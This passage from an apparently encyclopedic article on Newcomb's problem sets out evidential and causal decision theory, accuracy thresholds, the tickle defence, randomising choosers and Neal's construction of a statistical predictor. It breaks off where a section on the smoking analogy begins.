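# Newcomb's problem when the predictor may be fallible, lying or simulated

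## The problem and the two standard answers

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A chooser may take one box or two, and the contents of one box depend on an earlier forecast of that choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first described it in print in 1969. It has stayed in the literature because two principles of rational choice that seldom conflict lead to opposite choices in this case, and philosophers have never settled which one to follow.

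Most of the debate assumes a reliable, honest predictor and a real game. But a predictor may make mistakes, lie, or predict by simulating the chooser's deliberation in detail, in which case the chooser might be the simulation. How well the usual arguments work in these cases depends on what they assume.

### The game

The chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor has already forecast this choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The chooser knows these rules and knows that the predictor is very accurate, but does not know what it forecast.

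| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Later versions of the problem differ slightly from Nozick's. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both of his boxes were opaque and that he spoke of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. They assume 90% accuracy instead, to have a number to calculate with. Neither difference affects the structure of the case. Nozick suggested that the predictor could be a being from another planet, with an advanced science, that the chooser knows to be friendly.

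### The two arguments

The case for one-boxing runs as follows.

1. Whichever act the chooser performs, the predictor has very probably forecast it.
2. So if the chooser one-boxes, the opaque box very probably holds $1,000,000, and if the chooser two-boxes, it is very probably empty.
3. The expected payoff conditional on one-boxing is therefore far higher than the expected payoff conditional on two-boxing.
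4. A rational chooser performs the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on performing it.
5. So a rational chooser one-boxes.

The case for two-boxing starts from the same table.

1. When the chooser chooses, the opaque box already holds $1,000,000 or already holds nothing, and neither act can change which.
2. If it holds $1,000,000, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000.
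3. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing.
4. When one act pays more than another in every possible state of the world, and neither act affects which state obtains, a rational chooser prefers the act that pays more.
5. So a rational chooser two-boxes.

Both sides accept the payoffs and the predictor's record, but they disagree about the fourth premise in each list. An act can be a sign of a good outcome without helping to cause it, and the dispute is about whether such a sign is a reason to act.

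The fourth premise of the two-boxing argument is the principle of dominance, and its proviso about not affecting the state is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also wasted effort if he is going to fail, and concludes that he should not study. The reasoning fails because studying makes passing more likely. Anyone who uses dominance therefore has to divide the world into states that do not depend on the act, and in Newcomb's problem there is more than one way to divide it. Schmidtz and Wright redraw the table with columns for whether the predictor is right:

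| | Predictor is correct | Predictor is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither act dominates, and since the left-hand column is very likely, one-boxing looks obviously better. But the columns of each table are independent of the act in one sense and dependent on it in another. The contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the choice, although the choice is strong evidence about them. The predictor is equally likely to be correct whichever act the chooser performs, but once the prediction has been made, the act determines whether it is correct. The choice of table therefore cannot settle the dispute, because anyone who prefers one table has already decided which kind of independence matters.

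### Evidential and causal decision theory

Each argument belongs to a general theory. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by their expected payoff conditional on the act being performed. For an act A and possible states S, its value is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × payoff(A, S),

where P(S | A) is the probability of the state given that the chooser performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the payoffs they can be expected to cause, holding fixed whatever the act does not affect. In the version that David Lewis published in 1981,

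U(A) = Σ P(K) × payoff(A, K).

Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full specification of how the things the chooser cares about do and do not depend causally on the present act. The EDT formula treats the act as evidence about the state, whereas the CDT formula uses the same probabilities for every act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had earlier reached the same verdict as CDT on Newcomb's problem by using the probability of a conditional ("if the chooser were to take one box, the forecast would have been one-boxing") instead of the conditional probability. Since the choice does not cause the forecast, that conditional is as probable as a forecast of one-boxing.

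Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the forecast is correct given the act, and set R = 0.9. EDT then gives

V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

For CDT the chooser needs a probability p that the opaque box holds the million, and the values are

U(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

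The predictor's accuracy does not appear in these expressions. It can affect p, since a chooser who expects to one-box will think the million is probably there, but p is still the same in both lines, so two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more.

| At R = 0.9 | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| CDT, chooser certain of one-boxing (p = 0.9) | $900,000 | $901,000 |
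| CDT, chooser certain of two-boxing (p = 0.1) | $100,000 | $101,000 |

CDT therefore favours two-boxing however accurate the predictor is, while EDT favours one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05% (Neal 2026, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*).

Nozick tried to show what is wrong with following evidence alone with a case that Schmidtz and Wright call Academic Disease. Joe's father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease genetically linked to a bent for academic work, or Tom, who did not have the disease. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but he reasons that if he chooses athletics, he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since nothing Joe does now can alter who his father was, and most readers will agree. But the analogy with Newcomb's problem is imperfect. Joe already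 knows that he prefers the academic life, and that preference is evidence about his father whichever career he picks, so his choice may add very little. In Newcomb's problem, the act is supposed to remain strong evidence even after the chooser has considered everything else they know.

Schmidtz and Wright also point out that the two-boxing argument depends heavily on its first premise. In their view, a chooser who knows that the choice has no influence on the opaque box should take both boxes, but one who cannot rule out such influence has reason to take only one. Suppose the chooser gives probability q to the hypothesis that the choice influences the forecast. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing gains $799,000 if that hypothesis is true and loses $1,000 if it is false, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff if q exceeds 1 in 800. This is ordinary causal reasoning by someone unsure of the causal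 facts. CDT yields two-boxing in the standard problem only because the chooser there is practically certain that the choice has no influence.

Professional philosophers remain divided. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, polled them in 2020. According to its *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 people who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two-boxing, 31% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing, and 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 respondents, 40% of the whole sample, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Decision theorists favoured two-boxing more strongly, with 73% of the 48 who answered choosing two boxes and 21% choosing one. That might be because expertise leads people to two-boxing, or because people who find causal reasoning natural are more likely to take up the subject, and the survey data cannot show which. Opinion has hardly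 changed, since the share for each answer at comparable departments moved by little more than one percentage point between 2009 and 2020.

### Acts and policies

So far the question has been which act to choose once the forecast has been made and the chooser is standing in front of the boxes. One can also judge a policy, meaning a rule for a whole type of situation, such as "always one-box" or "one-box with probability 0.8". The difference matters because a chooser may hold a policy before the predictor makes its forecast, and the forecast may depend on that policy.

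According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist may say that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the disposition will prompt the predictor to put in the million. The same theorist may still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational. These views are consistent because the disposition affects what the predictor puts in the box, while the act does not.

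The ex ante optimal policy is the policy with the highest expected payoff when judged before the situation arises, taking into account its link to the prediction. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, write the value of a policy π as E[u | π]. This is the average payoff given that the chooser has policy π, with the forecast and everything else that depends on the policy varying accordingly. At 90% accuracy "always one-box" is worth $900,000 and "always two-box" $101,000, so one-boxing is ex ante optimal. These are the same figures EDT gives, because the definition conditions on the policy as EDT conditions on the act. A causal version would give less stable answers. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor that bases its forecast on the chooser's DNA at birth. After the birth, a change of policy can no longer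 affect the forecast, so CDT favours two-boxing even as a policy. The term "ex ante optimal" here always has the evidential sense.

EDT and ex ante optimality agree about the standard problem but differ when both boxes are transparent and the chooser can see the million before choosing. Neal reports that advocates of both EDT and CDT widely think it rational to take both boxes in that case, because the act no longer tells the chooser anything about the contents. But a good predictor would leave the box empty for someone disposed to take both on seeing the million. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* discusses an essay by the philosopher Greene, who proposes to assess decision theories by how well they serve the people who use them. Applied to dispositions, his test favours one-boxing even with transparent boxes.

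### What the standard statement assumes

Short statements of the problem leave a lot unsaid. Neal spells out thirteen conditions, some of which other writers seldom or never make explicit. The ones that matter most for the arguments above are these:

- The predictor fills the boxes before the chooser deliberates, and nobody alters the contents afterwards. The chooser then has ample time to think and is free to change their mind.
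- The predictor is part of the physical world. It forecasts from evidence and cannot see the future.
- The forecast is correct with probability R for one-boxers and with the same probability for two-boxers.
- The chooser knows the rules and the accuracy, and has good enough evidence for both to ignore the possibility of being mistaken.
- Nothing else the chooser knows, about themselves or about the predictor's method, makes R the wrong figure for their own case.
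- Only money matters to the chooser, and each extra dollar matters equally.
- There is one round. The chooser has no reason to build a reputation and no interest in what anyone else wins or loses.
- The predictor is honest: it fills the opaque box by the rule it has announced.
- The game is real, with real boxes, real money and a real chooser.

Neal's requirement that the chooser treat the rules as certain covers both honesty and reality, for which he has no separate conditions. This is probably why the usual debate rarely mentions either.

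The argument for one-boxing needs a predictor that is reliable about one-boxers and two-boxers separately. Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with noticing that it is not enough for 90% of all forecasts to be correct. Suppose nine people in ten take both boxes, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody. It is right 90% of the time, but every one-boxer finds an empty box, so even EDT favours taking both.

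Nozick also stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the chooser will randomise, say by tossing a coin. Neal objects that this restriction is unmotivated and compares it to a rule against choosers whose reasoning involves logarithms. He has a point, since randomising is ordinary in games. But letting choosers randomise makes the problem harder to state. A chooser who has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8 can often work out what a competent predictor must have forecast, and the randomly selected act is then no longer evidence about what the box contains.

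The variants below drop several of these conditions, starting with the predictor's high accuracy and then the chooser's lack of inside information about how the forecast works. A predictor that simulates the chooser complicates the timing, because the copy deliberates before the box is filled and the chooser may be unable to tell whether they are the copy. Later variants drop the assumptions that the predictor is honest and that the game is real. If the chooser is an artificial agent that will receive many such offers, it is also unsafe to assume a single round.

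## How accurate the predictor must be

EDT recommends one-boxing once the predictor is accurate enough, and the accuracy it needs depends on the two sums of money. Let K be the sum in the transparent box and M the sum that may be in the opaque one. A one-boxer wins M if the forecast is right. A two-boxer wins K for certain, and M as well if the forecast is wrong. At accuracy R, therefore,

V(one-boxing) = R × M

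V(two-boxing) = K + (1 − R) × M.

One-boxing has the higher value when

R > 1/2 + K/(2M).

With the usual sums, the threshold is 0.5005. It rises to 0.55 if M is ten times K and to 0.75 if M is twice K. If the two sums are equal, no predictor is accurate enough. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses the ten-to-one version to test artificial learning agents, with a predictor that reads the agent's policy. At an accuracy of exactly 0.55, the average reward is the same however often the agent one-boxes. The best policy is always to one-box above that accuracy and always to two-box below it.

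CDT has no such threshold. Under CDT, two-boxing is worth exactly K more than one-boxing whatever the probability that the opaque box is full, so CDT recommends taking both boxes whether the predictor is right 51% or 99.9% of the time. EDT and CDT therefore give different recommendations once the predictor is slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Under EDT, at 51% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $510,000 and two-boxing is worth $491,000.

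Nozick expected people to require much higher accuracy before they would take only one box. He presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both, although one-boxing then has an expected payoff of $600,000 against $401,000. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about how people would behave, and there is some evidence for this in the letters that readers of *Scientific American* sent in about the problem. Nozick later reviewed them, and Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed the review in 1974. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Many of the one-boxers had done the calculation and said they would one-box at any accuracy of at least 0.5005. People who write to a magazine about a puzzle are not a random sample, and these readers had no money at stake, but some people clearly do say they would one-box at 0.6, which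 Nozick thought nobody would do. If most people did switch somewhere between 0.6 and near-certainty, they would be following neither EDT nor CDT, since the recommendations of both theories stay the same throughout that range.

One of the letters, from the political scientist William Riker, suggested that people choose differently only because they value money differently. Nozick replied that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem may still make the same choices among ordinary gambles. Riker's explanation also fails numerically. Suppose a chooser has $10,000 in savings and values wealth by its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same. The first thousand dollars then matter much more to this person than the last thousand of a million, but the accuracy needed to favor one-boxing rises only to about 0.505. This ordinary kind of caution therefore cannot explain why anyone would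 two-box against a predictor that is right nine times in ten.

The R in these formulas is the chooser's own probability that the forecast is correct. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, makes the related point that a chooser faces Newcomb's problem as long as they believe that someone has predicted their choice, whether or not a suitable predictor exists. A chooser who is unsure how good the predictor is can average over the possibilities, provided the choice gives no information about which is true. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the predictor is guessing and a 10% chance that it is right 99% of the time should expect a correct forecast with probability 0.549. With the usual payoffs, this person should still one-box according to EDT.

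### When the accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers

A predictor may be better at recognising one kind of chooser than the other. Let R1 be the probability of a correct forecast for those who one-box, and R2 the probability for those who two-box. The values become R1 × M and K + (1 − R2) × M, so EDT recommends one-boxing when

R1 + R2 > 1 + K/M.

The condition is easier to understand as R1 − (1 − R2) > K/M. The left-hand side is the probability of finding the money as a one-boxer minus the probability of finding it as a two-boxer. With the usual sums, this difference only has to exceed one in a thousand. One-boxing can be worth more even if the predictor is wrong about most one-boxers. For example, if R1 is 0.3 and R2 is 0.9, one-boxing is worth $300,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

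In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran an experiment in which R1 and R2 differed. They offered 40 people a choice between one box, which might contain 250 points, and that box plus another containing 20. They told the participants that a computer program had predicted their preference, and that 92% of those who took one box had found the 250 points, against 17% of those who took both. So R1 was supposedly 0.92 and R2 0.83. Their sum, 1.75, is far above the 1.08 that EDT requires for taking one box at these stakes, and 65% of the participants took one box. Neal points out that no such program existed and that the stakes were about a dollar, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do for a million.

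The condition also explains why a predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everybody gives no reason to one-box, however good its overall record. If 990 of 1,000 people two-box, this predictor is right 99% of the time, but R1 is 0 and R2 is 1, so their sum is only 1. A very skilful predictor that recognised all ten one-boxers and misjudged ten of the 990 two-boxers would also be right 99% of the time, but its R1 would be 1 and its R2 about 0.99.

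The distinction comes from Levi (1978), *Newcomb's many problems*, which first appeared in 1975. According to Neal, Levi argued that the usual description specifies only a high overall accuracy rate and therefore leaves the solution indeterminate. Neal answers that we can stipulate high accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers separately, which is the natural way to describe a skilful predictor. This fixes the thought experiment, but it would not help someone judge a real predictor from its record, because in a case like Levi's, 1,000 past games include only ten in which the player one-boxed.

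A predictor's good record might also be due to luck. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) defends one-boxing but accepts that the chooser should take both boxes if the predictor has merely guessed well so far. Its argument requires that the predictor's success is not an accident, so that the chooser can expect it to continue.

### Whether the accuracy applies to the chooser

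Even the right pair of accuracies gives averages for a population, and choosers usually know things about themselves that those averages leave out. The economist William Bamberger made this complaint in one of the letters that Nozick reviewed, writing that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of people who take one box and people who take two, when what matters is what a given individual would get from each choice.

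EDT can accommodate part of the complaint, because properly applied it uses the chooser's own probabilities, conditional on the act and everything else the chooser knows. The population figure R is the right one only if none of this other knowledge changes it. Neal observes that this is easier to believe when the predictor is very accurate. If it is right about 90% of people, you may suspect that some peculiarity puts you among the other 10%, but if it is right about 99.99%, it is harder to believe that you are peculiar enough to be in the remaining 0.01%. Leslie (1991) addresses the doubt more directly by imagining a chooser who has faced the boxes 20,000 times, often deciding as randomly as possible at the last moment, and whose choice the predictor has got right every time.

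Sometimes a chooser knows a fact that *screens off* the act from the forecast, meaning that for someone who knows the fact, the act gives no further information about the forecast. Viger and colleagues give an example, apparently unintentionally. Two contestants on a game show have each been interviewed by Cassandra, an oracle whose forecasts are right 99% of the time. The first, a single working parent, reasons that most people who pick one box win the million, does the same and wins. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates in the audience have just scoffed at the first contestant for not taking the extra $1,000. When the host asks whether Cassandra knew about her studies, she says Cassandra asked about nothing else. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000.

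The story makes fun of two-boxers, but Neal argues that the student does not face a genuine Newcomb problem. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes and that Cassandra had no other evidence, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty and that one-boxing would win her nothing. Her being a philosophy student screens off her choice from the forecast, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes.

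Neal then tries to repair the case by supposing that the student has just arrived from a career in military intelligence, does not know what philosophers think about the problem, and hears no comment from the audience. If she regards herself as a typical philosophy student, her choice is now evidence of what philosophy students generally do, and hence of what Cassandra forecast. But if she thinks her background makes her unusual, her choice is again not evidence of the forecast, because Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without being able to predict former intelligence officers. Whether a predictor that works from such categories can ever create a genuine Newcomb problem depends on how much the chooser knows about its method.

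### The tickle defence

Screening off can also come from introspection. Suppose that the predictor detects only a person's first inclination, that half of all people incline towards each option, and that nine in ten end up acting as they were first inclined. The predictor is then right 90% of the time about one-boxers and about two-boxers alike. But a chooser who has noticed their own inclination, and knows how the predictor works, faces one of these two situations:

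| First inclination | Opaque box | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |

In either row the act carries no news about the opaque box, so EDT recommends two-boxing.

Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence. The name comes from a medical case in which a hidden condition causes both cancer and an urge to smoke. Someone who notices the urge, or "tickle", already has evidence of the condition, and deciding not to smoke does not weaken that evidence. Ellery Eells developed the argument in detail in the early 1980s. It defends EDT in cases like Nozick's Academic Disease, where the theory seems to give foolish advice, by showing that it would not give that advice to a self-aware chooser. Applied to Newcomb's problem, the argument would make EDT recommend two-boxing. Ahmed has suggested that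 Shafir and Tversky's participants assumed the program worked by detecting initial inclinations, in which case EDT would have told them to take both boxes. Neal accepts the inference but sees little reason to think that they assumed this.

How widely the defence applies depends on the predictor's accuracy. A predictor that detects only people's first inclinations cannot be right more often than people act on them. If one chooser in ten changes their mind and the predictor is still right 99% of the time, it must be detecting something else, such as signs that a change of mind is coming. Viger and colleagues describe someone who first convinces herself that she will one-box, infers that Cassandra must have been convinced too, and then takes both boxes. Cassandra can detect signs of this plan as well, so the opaque box is empty. With such a predictor, a chooser who feels a firm intention to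 one-box still does not know what was predicted.

Viger and colleagues' case for one-boxing relies on this gap in self-knowledge. In their account, a person's psychological make-up causes both the forecast and the choice, and a rational person's states of mind cohere over time, so the choice is the last stage of a process already under way at the interview. They compare the choice to the follow-through in a golf swing, which comes after the ball has left the club and cannot affect its flight. But a golfer who plans to stop at impact will hit the ball badly. They agree that a friend who steps in at the last minute without having been interviewed by Cassandra should take both boxes.

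A causal decision theorist can accept nearly all of this. In Academic Disease, a gene is also a common cause: it leads to both an early death and a taste for scholarship. Giving up scholarship to avoid the disease would still be foolish, so a common cause alone cannot justify one-boxing. Viger and colleagues must also claim that a committed one-boxer who switched at the last moment would be irrational because the switch clashed with her earlier states of mind. But people often change their minds for good reasons, and this claim assumes that the two-boxing argument is not such a reason.

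### Randomising

A chooser might try to beat the predictor by tossing a coin. Nozick ruled this out by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomise. In an example of Neal's without this rule, half of the choosers one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart but cannot foresee how any individual will choose, so it forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. Its forecasts are correct for 80% of those who end up one-boxing and 80% of those who end up two-boxing.

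If the predictor is 80% accurate, the standard formula gives an expected $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing. But a chooser who has decided to toss a weighted coin and one-box with probability 0.8 can infer that the million is in the box. To them, the forecast is then certain to be right if they one-box and certain to be wrong if they two-box. Neal suggests weakening the problem's requirement so that the accuracy R need only be the chooser's probability, before the coin lands, that the forecast is correct. That probability is still 0.8, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

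What a randomising policy earns depends on how the predictor responds to it. Suppose the predictor knows the chooser's probability of one-boxing but cannot foresee the outcome of the randomising. It might follow Nozick's rule, forecast whichever act is more likely, or put the million in with the same probability as the chooser one-boxes. The average payoffs are then:

| Probability of one-boxing | Nozick's rule | Forecast the likelier act | Match the probability |
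|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.8 | $200 | $1,000,200 | $800,200 |
| 0.51 | $490 | $1,000,490 | $510,490 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Only the predictor that forecasts the likelier act can be exploited. The best policy against it is to one-box with a probability just above one half, which gains less than $500 over always one-boxing. The matching rule removes that gain without singling out people who randomise, so it is a less arbitrary way to achieve what Nozick wanted. But, as Neal notes, a predictor that matches a chooser's fifty-fifty policy will be right about that chooser only half the time.

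Some choices that seem random are still predictable. Neal gives the example of a person who decides to one-box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The result may surprise the chooser, but a predictor that could follow their thoughts in enough detail would know it in advance. Randomising can also benefit the chooser when a predictor runs several unreliable simulations of them.

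### An infallible predictor

At the other extreme, the predictor is certain to be right. EDT then values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. Many people who would take both boxes if the predictor were merely excellent feel that this case is different, because two of the four outcomes are now impossible. Viger and colleagues stress that nobody can leave with $1,001,000, so aiming for it seems misguided.

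Gibbard and Harper held that the argument for two-boxing still applies when the predictor is perfect. The disagreement is about what would have happened if a successful one-boxer had taken both boxes. Viger and colleagues answer that the opaque box would have been empty, since a perfect predictor would have foreseen the different choice. This is a *backtracking* counterfactual, which supposes a different present and infers a different past. Lewis held that in ordinary contexts we keep the past fixed when we consider such alternatives. On his reading, the million would still have been there, the chooser would have collected $1,001,000, and the predictor would have made its first mistake. The predictor can still be certain to be right in fact, because it would have been wrong only if the chooser had chosen differently.

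Ahmed, who defends EDT, also argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that it is irrational to treat a certainly correct predictor as a special case, and that the temptation to do so is a well-documented cognitive illusion. Raising the accuracy from 0.999 to 1 only increases EDT's gap in favour of one-boxing from $997,000 to $999,000, and CDT's gap in favour of two-boxing stays at $1,000. So a two-boxer who would switch to one-boxing if the predictor were infallible needs a reason that neither theory supplies. Neal leaves the case aside because he does not see how a perfect predictor could exist or how a chooser could be absolutely certain of having met one.

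### Whether the problem describes two games

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, argue that all this attention to accuracy is misplaced. In their view the problem describes two different games, and each has an uncontroversial answer. They write y for the choice and g for the forecast, and ask how the joint probability of the two breaks down. A player they call Fearful uses

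P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y).

The prediction algorithm fixes the first factor, the probability of each forecast given each choice, and the player controls only the second. If the algorithm is accurate enough, Fearful should one-box. A player they call Realist assumes that the choice is independent of the forecast:

P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g).

Realist should two-box whatever P(g), the probability of each forecast, is. If each choice has some chance of occurring and the forecast varies with the choice, no joint distribution of choices and forecasts fits both descriptions of the game. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the paradox comes from an incomplete statement of the game, and that the algorithm's accuracy is irrelevant.

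Neal replies that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of the problem, that the predictor has some skill. The condition for unequal accuracies confirms this. If the predictor has no skill, its forecast is independent of the choice. R1 is then the probability of a one-box forecast and R2 the probability of a two-box forecast, so they add up to 1, and EDT would two-box as well.

A causal decision theorist does not have to be Realist either. Suppose half of all choosers one-box, the predictor is 90% accurate, and the chooser has no idea yet which group they will join. The forecast and the choice are then strongly correlated, as in Fearful's game. A causal decision theorist accepts the correlation but gives the million its overall probability of one half under both acts, because neither act affects what is in the box. The expected value is then $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for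 two-boxing. The two sides can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about which ones should guide the choice.

Wolpert and Benford's formulas cannot express that disagreement, because they record which events are correlated but not what causes what. The omission also weakens Wolpert and Benford's claim that nothing changes if the algorithm delivers its "prediction" after the choice. If the algorithm could observe the choice and the predictor filled the box afterwards, one-boxing would cause the million to be there, so CDT would recommend it.

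## Predictors that work from group statistics

Ahmed wrote in 2014 that Newcomb's problem is science fiction and that no real person will ever face it. Neal disagrees, and describes in detail how someone with plenty of money and few scruples could run the game today. His version uses a statistical predictor, which sorts people into categories by ordinary facts about them and predicts each person's choice from how often others in the same category have taken one box. This predictor could never be right 99.99% of the time, but EDT and CDT disagree once accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Neal's version also specifies what causes what, which Wolpert and Benford's formulas left out. A chooser's background influences the choice, similar backgrounds influenced the people in the predictor's data, and the choice has no effect on what is in the box.

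### Building the predictor

The predictor first needs to divide people into categories. Most traits differ between groups on average. Neal remarks that philosophy graduate students surely differ from the general public in their fondness for popcorn and their skill at backgammon, and that it would be a coincidence if they one-boxed at exactly the same rate. Such a broad group contains many one-boxers and many two-boxers, so the predictor combines attributes. Neal's example defines 16 categories with four yes-or-no questions: whether the person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. An attribute can be useful even if it doesn't influence the choice; height, for instance, may help only because it is correlated with sex.

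For each category, the predictor then needs its share of the population (w) and the proportion of its members who one-box (q). It can find the shares by counting. The one-boxing rates are harder to find, because what people say they would do in a hypothetical game is a poor guide to what they would do with real money. The predictor therefore has to have a large sample of people play what they believe is a real game, which means lying to them about its own record.

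The obvious next step is to forecast whichever act is more common in a person's category. But this usually makes the predictor better at recognising one kind of chooser than the other, and the standard problem has a single accuracy R for both. Neal's predictor gets round this by randomising. It forecasts one-boxing for members of category i with probability p_i, so that its accuracy for one-boxers and for two-boxers is

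R1 = Σ p_i q_i w_i / Σ q_i w_i

R2 = Σ (1 − p_i)(1 − q_i) w_i / Σ (1 − q_i) w_i.

The predictor looks for values of p_i that make R1 and R2 equal. In an example with two categories, the population divides as follows:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One-boxing rate | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| One-boxers, as a share of everybody | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Two-boxers, as a share of everybody | 0.76 | 0.09 |

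If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each category, it is right about 0.11/0.15 = 73.3% of one-boxers and 0.76/0.85 = 89.4% of two-boxers. It can equalise these accuracies by forecasting one-boxing for everybody in category 2 and for a randomly selected 13.9% of category 1. It then predicts a few more one-boxers correctly and fewer two-boxers, and both accuracies come to 77.0%. This is the highest equal accuracy possible for these two groups.

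Equalising R1 and R2 lowers their sum from about 1.63 to 1.54, which reduces EDT's advantage for one-boxing from about $626,000 to $540,000. It can also require odd forecasts. Suppose all one-boxers belong to a category that makes up a tenth of the population, and 40% of that category one-box. The best equal accuracy is then 0.941, and to achieve it the predictor must forecast one-boxing for 94% of the category, although most of its members take both boxes. The purpose of equalising is to match the usual statement of the problem, and EDT and CDT would still disagree without it.

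The last step is to repeat the process. People in the sample chose after hearing that the predictor had an accuracy of, say, 0.8. If their one-boxing rates allow an accuracy of only 0.77, the announcement was false, so the predictor announces a lower figure to a new sample. It continues until the observed rates allow the announced accuracy. The announcement is then true, and later choosers can believe it on the basis of real results.

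Neal admits that the process might never reach a useful figure. If people are told 0.7, their behavior might allow an accuracy of only 0.65; if they are told 0.65, it might allow only 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. He thinks this is unlikely, because people have no obvious reason to become less predictable as the announced accuracy falls. Shafir and Tversky's experiment gives his view a little support. Their program was fictitious, but they later found a simple rule, applied to participants' earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They selected the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably be less accurate for others, but its accuracy could fall considerably and still exceed 0.5005.

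A predictor could use more attributes to improve its accuracy. Twenty yes-or-no questions define over a million categories, so counting how many people one-box in each category would require a sample of hundreds of millions. A statistical model that considers only pairwise relations among the attributes and the choice needs just 231 parameters. The predictor could use this model to group people by their estimated probability of one-boxing, then measure the actual rate of one-boxing in each group on a new sample. Errors in the model would make the groups less informative without making the measured rates wrong.

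### What the chooser may know

A chooser who knows too much does not face Newcomb's problem, as the philosophy student questioned by Cassandra showed. Suppose you know your category and the probability p that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it. Then the million is there with probability p whether you take one box or two, so EDT recommends two-boxing. If you have no idea which category you are in, the announced R is the right figure for you. It is easy to keep choosers from knowing their category when the categories depend on brain volume or gene variants.

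Neal also considers intermediate cases, where choosers know their category but not how often its members one-box. A chooser's own decision is then evidence about that rate. Choosers who one-box should raise their estimate of the rate, and with it the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing. In examples with two categories and an announced accuracy of 0.7, a chooser who begins with no view about the rates should assign a probability of exactly 0.7 to a correct forecast if the categories are equally large. If the categories contain 80% and 20% of the population, that probability is 0.717 for a chooser in the larger category and 0.631 for one in the smaller.

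The probability of a correct forecast can also depend on facts that choosers know about themselves but the predictor doesn't. Neal's examples are whether they have read Nozick's paper and whether they have developed a headache while deliberating. In one calculation, 80% of people have one version of such a trait and 20% have the other. The probability of a correct forecast is then about 0.73 for people with the common version and 0.56 for people with the rare one.

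Neal treats such departures from R as a threat to the construction, because his definition of the problem requires the announced accuracy to hold for each chooser. They matter much less for the disagreement between EDT and CDT. With the usual payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing if R1 + R2 exceeds 1.001, and the total exceeds this in every numerical example he gives of a chooser who does not know the rates. In the most lopsided example, the forecast is correct with probability 0.769 if the chooser one-boxes and 0.287 if the chooser two-boxes, which still adds up to 1.056. The conflict can therefore arise for people who do not think of themselves as perfectly typical, but real people know far more about themselves than these examples allow, so nobody can be sure how many would face it.

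### From smoking to Newcomb's problem

Neal thinks a chooser who meets this predictor should take both boxes. To persuade one-boxers, he starts with a case in which nearly everyone accepts CDT's answer and changes it in stages until it becomes Newcomb's problem.

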